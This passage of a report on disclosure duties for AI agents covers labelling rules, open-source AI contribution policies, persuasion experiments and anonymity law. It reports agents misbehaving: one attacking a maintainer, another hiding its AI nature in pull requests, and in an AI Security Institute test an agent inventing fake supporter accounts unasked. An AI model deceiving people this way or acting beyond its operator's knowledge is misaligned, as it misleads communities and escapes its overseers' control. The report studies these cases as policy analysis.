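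Many agents may never read the policy. Paul Norman, an OpenStreetMap developer, said such documents help only "those willing to be helped". In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, Norman (2026) was about to suggest stricter treatment of pull requests that fail automated tests, until he checked the data and found that most AI pull requests pass. In *Add AI policy* (2026), a discussion among Bitcoin developers, one commenter made a similar point about policies written for humans and suggested adding instructions for AI tools. Reviewers of a related proposal, Bitcoin Core's *doc* (2026), mostly supported an AI contribution policy, though one rejected the idea.

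AutoGPT, a project that builds AI agents, had already found that better documentation made no difference. It then put its instructions in files that coding agents read automatically, stored next to the relevant code, and warned that it would close any pull request that ignored its template. Agents complied before the project had enforced the warning. Nicholas Tindle, an AutoGPT maintainer, now treats a departure from the template as a sign that the contributor is probably human.

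AutoGPT also requires contributors to sign a licence agreement through a browser and closes pull requests if the agreement is still unsigned after a week. Tindle recommends this as a way to detect humans, because agents are currently bad at logging in. It is a fairly weak test of who wrote the code, since an operator can sign on an agent's behalf and some agents can control a browser. But if the operator does sign, at least one person has noticed the contribution.

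Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, changed the incentives instead. He stopped paying rewards for security reports after a flood of AI-written ones, Axios reports. People who want to help can still report flaws, but sending hundreds of guesses can no longer earn a reward.

### Figures on compliance and enforcement

The most useful figures would be the share of automated accounts that carry a label and the share of contributors who disclose AI use when a project asks. X's rules and the coverage of Reddit's and Instagram's labels don't give the number of labelled accounts. Calculating compliance would also require the number of unlabelled bots. A site with 9,000 labelled bots would have 90% compliance if it had 1,000 unlabelled ones, but 9% if it had 91,000.

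The available figures mostly count enforcement or its targets:

| Figure | Why it isn't a compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day for spam and harmful bot activity | It doesn't separate LLM agents from ordinary spam, or count the accounts that Reddit misses |
| On Wikipedia, edits by accounts blocked for LLM use were doubling about every 100 days in October 2025 | It includes people who pasted in AI text, and rises if editors become stricter |
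| Fewer than 5% of the security reports that curl received in 2025 were legitimate | It is Stenberg's estimate of quality, not of how many reporters used or disclosed AI |

The Reddit figure comes from Foundation, and the Wikipedia figure comes from The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper. Doubling every 100 days would mean roughly a twelvefold rise in a year, much more than volunteers could match by working longer hours.

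Barrak and colleagues found that pull requests with an agent's signature only in the commits outnumbered openly marked ones by 2.6 to 1. This is the closest thing to a disclosure rate for code, but most of the projects may never have asked for disclosure.

X's terms make outside measurement harder. Developers who use its data need written permission to publish research that tries to identify violations of X's policies. This restriction seems to cover a study of how many bots lack a label. X has a separate application process for researchers seeking data access under the EU's Digital Services Act.

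### What a self-declared label can do

A label that operators apply themselves is good evidence that an account is automated, because people rarely have a reason to pose as bots, but a missing label is very weak evidence that an account is human. An operator who wants fifty personas to pass as different people won't apply it, so the platform must find those accounts some other way. When Twitter introduced its label, it didn't plan to audit even the accounts that used it, according to TechYes' *Twitter labels automated bot accounts*.

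Labels can make a detector's flags less reliable. In the first section's example, 10,000 of a site's 1,000,000 accounts were agents, and 32% of the detector's flags were correct. If half of those agents labelled themselves, the detector would catch 4,750 of the other 5,000 but still wrongly flag 19,800 humans, so the share of correct flags would fall to 19%. The labels would still help the site by halving the number of hidden agents.

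A labelling rule is more useful for removing an agent than for finding one. It makes hiding the automation a reason to remove the account, so a moderator doesn't have to argue that the posts were harmful, which is difficult if they were polite and accurate. The moderators of r/changemyview could object to the Zurich researchers' accounts on this ground even though many users had found the comments persuasive. Moderators still need separate evidence that a machine runs the account.

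The rule also gives honest operators an easy way to correct an omission. If a moderator asks about an unlabelled bot, its operator can register it and keep running it. An operator who instead claims that a human runs the account has made a specific false statement, which the site can hold against them if evidence later shows the account is a bot.

Disclosure rules work only if honest operators have something to gain from disclosing. TomWikiAssist was blocked after it admitted to being an agent, and Lebleu said editors were lucky it had been open, since other operators have an interest in hiding. Wikipedia has an approval process for bots with narrow, predictable tasks, but an operator whose agent writes articles has no realistic chance of approval and is left to either stay away or conceal the agent.

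## Which disclosure duties should apply

A disclosure duty is an obligation to reveal that a machine runs an account or made a contribution, or to reveal who is behind it. After MJ Rathbun's attack on him, Scott Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that there should be rules on AI identification, operator liability and traceable ownership, and that platforms should be obliged to enforce them. Someone could reasonably support one of these rules and oppose the others. For example, labelling an account "AI agent" places little burden on an honest operator, but a public register of operators' names could endanger a dissident.

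### The choices in a duty

A rule has to settle who owes the duty, what triggers it, what that party must reveal and who gets to see it. Each possible party has something useful to contribute and something it can't do:

| Party | What it can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Knows the agent's purpose and can stop it | Often impossible to find |
| Model developer | Can influence every agent built on its model | Can't control altered copies of an open-weight model |
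| Maker of the agent software | Can add a notice to every post by default | Users can edit open-source software |
| Platform | Can show a label beside every post | Has to find out which accounts are machines |

The broadest trigger for a disclosure duty is automation, which covers a harmless weather bot as well as an agent posing as a developer. Autonomy is closer to what worries maintainers, but outsiders can't see how closely a person supervised the work. A rule triggered by deception usually requires proof of the operator's intent. A rule triggered by scale wouldn't cover a lone agent, and enforcing it would mean linking accounts that an operator keeps separate. A rule triggered by high stakes requires lawmakers to decide in advance which stakes count, such as a sale, an election or the security of widely used software.

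A disclosure duty may cover whether an account is run by an AI agent, who operates the agent, or what its purpose is. Telling readers that an account is run by an AI agent doesn't tell them whom to complain to or what the agent is trying to achieve. The information can go to everyone, only to the platform, or to an authority that asks for it during an investigation.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that transparency obligations extend beyond the people who talk to an agent to anyone whose rights or interests its actions affect, such as a person whose account it changes through another program. Finding and notifying all these people would be hard. An agent that works across borders also faces conflicting rules. *AI Identity* warns that it may comply with the EU's transparency requirements and still violate China's labelling rules.

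### Who supports what

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was an early supporter of universal labels, and a 2018 US Senate bill proposed something similar. California's failed AB 410 came close to a universal rule. Such a rule is simple to state, and nobody has to prove what the operator intended.

*Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) favors narrow duties for particular kinds of bot, each justified by a specific harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* similarly suggests that California's existing law, which is limited to sales and votes, could serve as a template. *I Smell a Bot*, a Houston Law Review comment, would instead expand the law's commercial part so that the law no longer appears to single out political content.

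A third group would keep the operator's identity private but traceable. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents taking economically significant actions carry a credential linked to a registered entity. A business would see only that the credential was valid, but investigators could trace the human behind it if necessary. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) would have agents identify to platforms both themselves and whoever authorised them, but by default show only that somebody had authorised them. It also proposes that platforms disclose which agents they block and why, which would help honest operators check in advance whether a site allows their agent.

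*Disclosure By Design* (2026) would make developers responsible for training models to say they are AI whenever someone asks, including when the question is "Are you a human?" The behaviour would be part of the model, so it wouldn't depend on the app or website around it. The paper presents this as a minimum to combine with other forms of disclosure. The European Commission already expects agents to disclose that they are AI without being asked.

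Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, prefers to rely on rules about conduct. In *Documentation*, a mailing-list reply about guidelines for the Linux kernel, Torvalds (2026) argues that the guidelines should treat AI as "just a tool". He calls AI "clearly a useful one" in a July message reproduced by Willison (2026). The kernel's rules still require a human to review and sign AI-assisted work, so this position keeps a person answerable without labelling the author as a machine.

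### What labels do to persuasion

Experiments give little reason to think that a plain AI label makes an agent less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, describe one with 1,500 UK adults, who chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Participants rated their support on a 100-point scale before and after. The bot was the same for everyone, but the information about it varied:

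| What participants were shown | Average shift towards the bot's position |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The AI label, plus the bot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The researchers could rule out an effect of the plain label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, so they hadn't overlooked it. Revealing the bot's purpose roughly halved how much it persuaded people and made them view the campaign's methods as less acceptable.

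However, at least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, realised that they had been talking to an AI. They therefore learned almost nothing from the label, whereas a forum user who had mistaken an agent for a person would learn that it was an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their results don't settle whether labels help in feeds, where readers may not know who wrote a post. They also cite earlier work in which Boissin and colleagues found that conversations were similarly persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human.

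The disclosure of purpose was also unusually candid because it quoted the bot's real instructions, including one to hide its persuasive goal. The experiment can't show which part mattered. Operators who write their own disclosures could make them much blander, so the researchers want such disclosures to be binding and auditable.

A label made little measurable difference in group discussion either. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested a bot called Alex that joined ten-minute chats about AI in healthcare and raised arguments nobody had mentioned. In the second of two experiments, with 2,611 people, groups mentioned an average of 15.4 distinct arguments without the bot, 17.4 with "Alex (Moderator)" and 16.6 with "Alex (AI Moderator)". The effect of the AI label wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show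 the label had no effect. The comparison is even less informative for Alex as an ordinary participant, because the bot had no significant effect in that role with or without the label.

More specific warnings can change how people see an AI without changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that a basic AI disclosure did not affect any measure of how people perceived a flattering chatbot. A warning that the chatbot was sycophantic slightly reduced moral trust, by 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on people's susceptibility to its advice. For written content, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy in a nationally representative UK sample but had limited effects beyond that.

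None of these experiments tested the use of many accounts to fake a majority. Labels might help most in that case, because readers could leave the AI accounts out of the count.

### Operators who ignore the duty

Torvalds wrote that people who submit AI slop "aren't going to document their patches as such". *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) largely supports this. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9% of the pull requests, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. These figures may understate disclosure among AI users in general, because the sample contains only pull requests that a maintainer had complained about.

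Many operators who don't disclose aren't trying to hide. They may have kept the default settings of products that don't disclose. Requiring the companies that make these products to build in a disclosure notice would change the behaviour of operators who never think about disclosure. It would also make concealment easier to prove, because an operator who has removed a built-in notice can't plausibly claim to have forgotten to disclose.

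*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that organisations admit only registered agents, much as they already turn away customers whose identity they can't verify. One organisation can start alone, and each that joins puts pressure on others to register their agents. This could work well for a bank, but less well for a forum, where an agent can sign up as a person. *How to Count AIs* has the same gap, because it proposes no new checks on people acting for themselves. Its proposed penalties, such as cutting unregistered agents off from the financial system, would affect an agent that handles money far more than one that posts opinions.

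Torvalds is therefore right that a documentation rule won't stop people determined to deceive. That is a good reason not to rely on such a rule for security, but it doesn't justify letting products hide AI involvement by default.

### Anonymous speech

Lamo and Calo consider a law that would require every automated account to say it is automated. Under the US First Amendment, the government needs a good enough reason to make people say something. Preventing consumer deception can justify disclosures in advertising, and protecting elections can justify naming the sponsor of a campaign advertisement. A reason that also covers an art project is much harder to find. @MagicRealismBot, for example, posts story ideas and may or may not be automated. Requiring the artist to resolve that ambiguity could spoil the work.

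A universal law could also fail to prevent the harm that motivated it. Labelled bots can still inflate a politician's following or flood a hashtag, because much of the damage comes from their numbers.

Lamo and Calo's main practical worry is enforcement. In their example, an account keeps criticising a politician, who reports it to a prosecutor as an undisclosed bot. The prosecutor has to find out who runs the account, and if a person is writing the posts, that person may have to give up their anonymity to prove it. US courts strongly protect anonymous political speech. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that required campaign literature to carry its issuer's name and address.

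When Lamo and Calo wrote, no established system let people prove they were human without revealing who they were. Personhood credentials now offer part of a solution, but they can't show who writes the posts, and a prosecutor wouldn't have to accept a private company's word that an account holder is human. Lamo and Calo recommend that any law include a way to prove compliance anonymously, and they suggest penalties for people who falsely report someone as a bot to silence them. Requiring the accuser to produce evidence of automation before anyone is unmasked would also help.

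Much of the danger of disclosure comes from revealing the operator's name, which a machine label doesn't do. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-identity policies could endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers, and suggest letting verified people post anonymously. Keeping the operator's name in a private record is safer than publishing it, but a platform can still leak the record or hand it to a hostile government. Wikipedia has a milder rule, under which approved bots name their operator's account but not the operator. Naming the account is probably enough for most agents that fix small bugs.

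Lamo and Calo also fear that labels would make it easy to block all bots, including those that criticise a government. This is a real risk, especially in countries with weak protection for speech. But many communities want labels so that their members can filter out bots, and it seems unreasonable to deny them that choice everywhere.

### Stigma and merit

A badly drafted duty could hurt people who only use AI to help them write. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants in total. Disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether or not people already suspected it, because AI use seemed less legitimate. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that the drop was smaller among people with positive views of AI. It also describes a study by Rae in which an AI label did not change how much readers trusted a text's quality,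 but made them consider its creator less qualified.

The penalty may disappear where everyone uses AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), 447 software engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority (junior or senior) and AI use. The AI label didn't bias their ratings of the code or its author's competence, but the seniority label biased both. An earlier study by Gai and colleagues found a penalty at a large technology company, but it came entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI.

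These results concern people who use AI, and reviewers may treat an agent differently. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less. They valued clear ownership statements and information about where the code came from. A contributor who writes "I have tested this and will maintain it" may therefore give a reviewer more useful information than one who only ticks a box marked "AI".

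The easiest way to protect people who write with AI help is to make the disclosure duty depend on whether a person or an agent runs the account. Someone who polishes a post with a chatbot would not have to disclose that, while an unattended agent would have to disclose what it is even if its prose sounded human. Borderline cases would remain, such as a person who approves an agent's posts without reading them.

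Supporters of judging contributions on merit object that a correct fix is correct whoever wrote it, and that a label invites prejudice. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) offers some support for the worry about prejudice. It asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automated tests. For changes that reorganise existing code, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-generated version than the human one, and 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. The paper treats these gaps as upper bounds, partly because the question about AI always came second.

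Some of that caution is reasonable, because automated tests can miss hidden side effects and an agent's operator may be unable to explain the change. But the experiment with 447 engineers suggests that facts about an author can distort a reviewer's judgement even when the code is identical. A project could reduce this bias by hiding seniority and AI labels until a reviewer has assessed the code, and then showing them before anyone accepts the code.

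Merit is a less convincing answer on a forum, where readers also judge an opinion by how many people seem to share it.

### False trust in accounts without labels

If a site labels some agents, readers may wrongly assume that every other account is human. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research on this "implied truth effect", in which people find items without a warning more credible when other items carry one, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. Labelled accounts can also lose readers' trust. In another study the paper cites, labelling human-written Airbnb profiles as AI-written reduced trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

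Suppose a site has 1,000,000 accounts, including 8,000 honest agents and 2,000 hostile ones. If every honest agent gets a label, the share of agents among the unlabelled accounts falls from 1% to about 0.2%. But the chance that an unlabelled account is a hostile agent stays at about 0.2%, so readers have no more reason than before to trust it with a password or a code review.

A platform could limit the misunderstanding by not calling unlabelled accounts "human" and by stating that operators apply the labels themselves. But the implied truth effect persisted even after an explanation of the policy, so wording alone probably won't eliminate the misunderstanding.

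### The duties applied to the four cases

| Duty | MJ Rathbun and Kai Gritun | Fedora | AISI test | Could anyone have checked compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label every automated account | Their operators | Whoever ran the agent | AISI | Only after establishing that a machine ran the account |
| Disclose only when deceiving people to win a sale or vote | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | With difficulty, because intent is hard to prove |
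| Register the operator privately | Their operators | Whoever ran the agent | AISI | The platform could check the record, but not who was using the account |
| Build disclosure into the product | Makers of the models and agent software | The same, though nobody has identified them | Anthropic, and whoever supplied the agent software | Yes, by testing the product, unless the operator had altered it |
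| Obey the project's conduct rules | Their operators | Whoever ran the agent | AISI | Mostly, from the public record |

A private register would have helped most in the Rathbun case. The agent admitted what it was when asked, but Shambaugh had no way to reach the person who could stop it. A duty on model developers to monitor agents would have helped less, because the operator spread the work across several providers. Training every model to answer honestly would still work when an operator uses several providers.

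Gritun came closest to triggering a disclosure duty based on sales. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that the agent emailed maintainers to seek paid work, but its email to Nolan Lawson said it was an AI, so that message would have complied. Its pull requests didn't disclose that it was an AI. They helped build the reputation it was selling, but they weren't offers.

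The Fedora contributor claims that someone hijacked his account, but this is unconfirmed. If it is true, the disclosure duties fell on an intruder who had no reason to follow them, and a register would have identified the victim instead. It's FOSS argues that this is why Fedora's AI policy could not apply. The conduct rules were still useful because enforcing them didn't require knowing who controlled the account.

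### A persona the operator never asked for

The agent in the AI Security Institute's test created its fake supporters without being told to, and the institute didn't know they existed. A duty that applies only when the operator intends to deceive wouldn't cover this case. A duty to label every account would, but the institute couldn't have labelled accounts it didn't know about. Even if the institute had registered its agent, the agent could still have opened unregistered accounts.

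Some of the responsibility belongs with the model's developer. AISI says it was previously unclear whether models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to deceive outsiders. A model trained as *Disclosure By Design* proposes should have admitted to being an AI if the maintainer had questioned one of the fake supporters. But it could have answered honestly from each account without revealing that they all belonged to one agent. Developers would also need to train agents not to invent extra identities, and test whether they invent them when a task becomes difficult.

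The operator is best placed to limit what an agent can do. It can block the agent from opening accounts or require a person to approve each account. AISI is introducing finer controls on internet access, along with monitoring that can stop an agent during a test. Neither measure requires predicting which persona an agent will invent.

An operator who discovers such a persona could also have a duty to correct the deception. AISI shut down the runs, told GitHub, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had dealt with. A law could require the same of any operator once they learn that their agent has posed as somebody else. Schroeder and colleagues propose that companies have a related duty to disclose promptly when they flag an account for signs of coordinated inauthentic activity, with a process for handling false positives.

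A duty that starts only when the operator knows rewards operators who never check on their agents. It would have to cover what a reasonably careful operator should have noticed, so operators would need to keep and read logs and track changes to the persona file. Rathbun's file, as The Shamblog reproduces it, included an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any changes to the text, yet the operator couldn't date some of them. If that operator had declared the agent's persona to GitHub on the first day, the declaration could have been wrong within two weeks.
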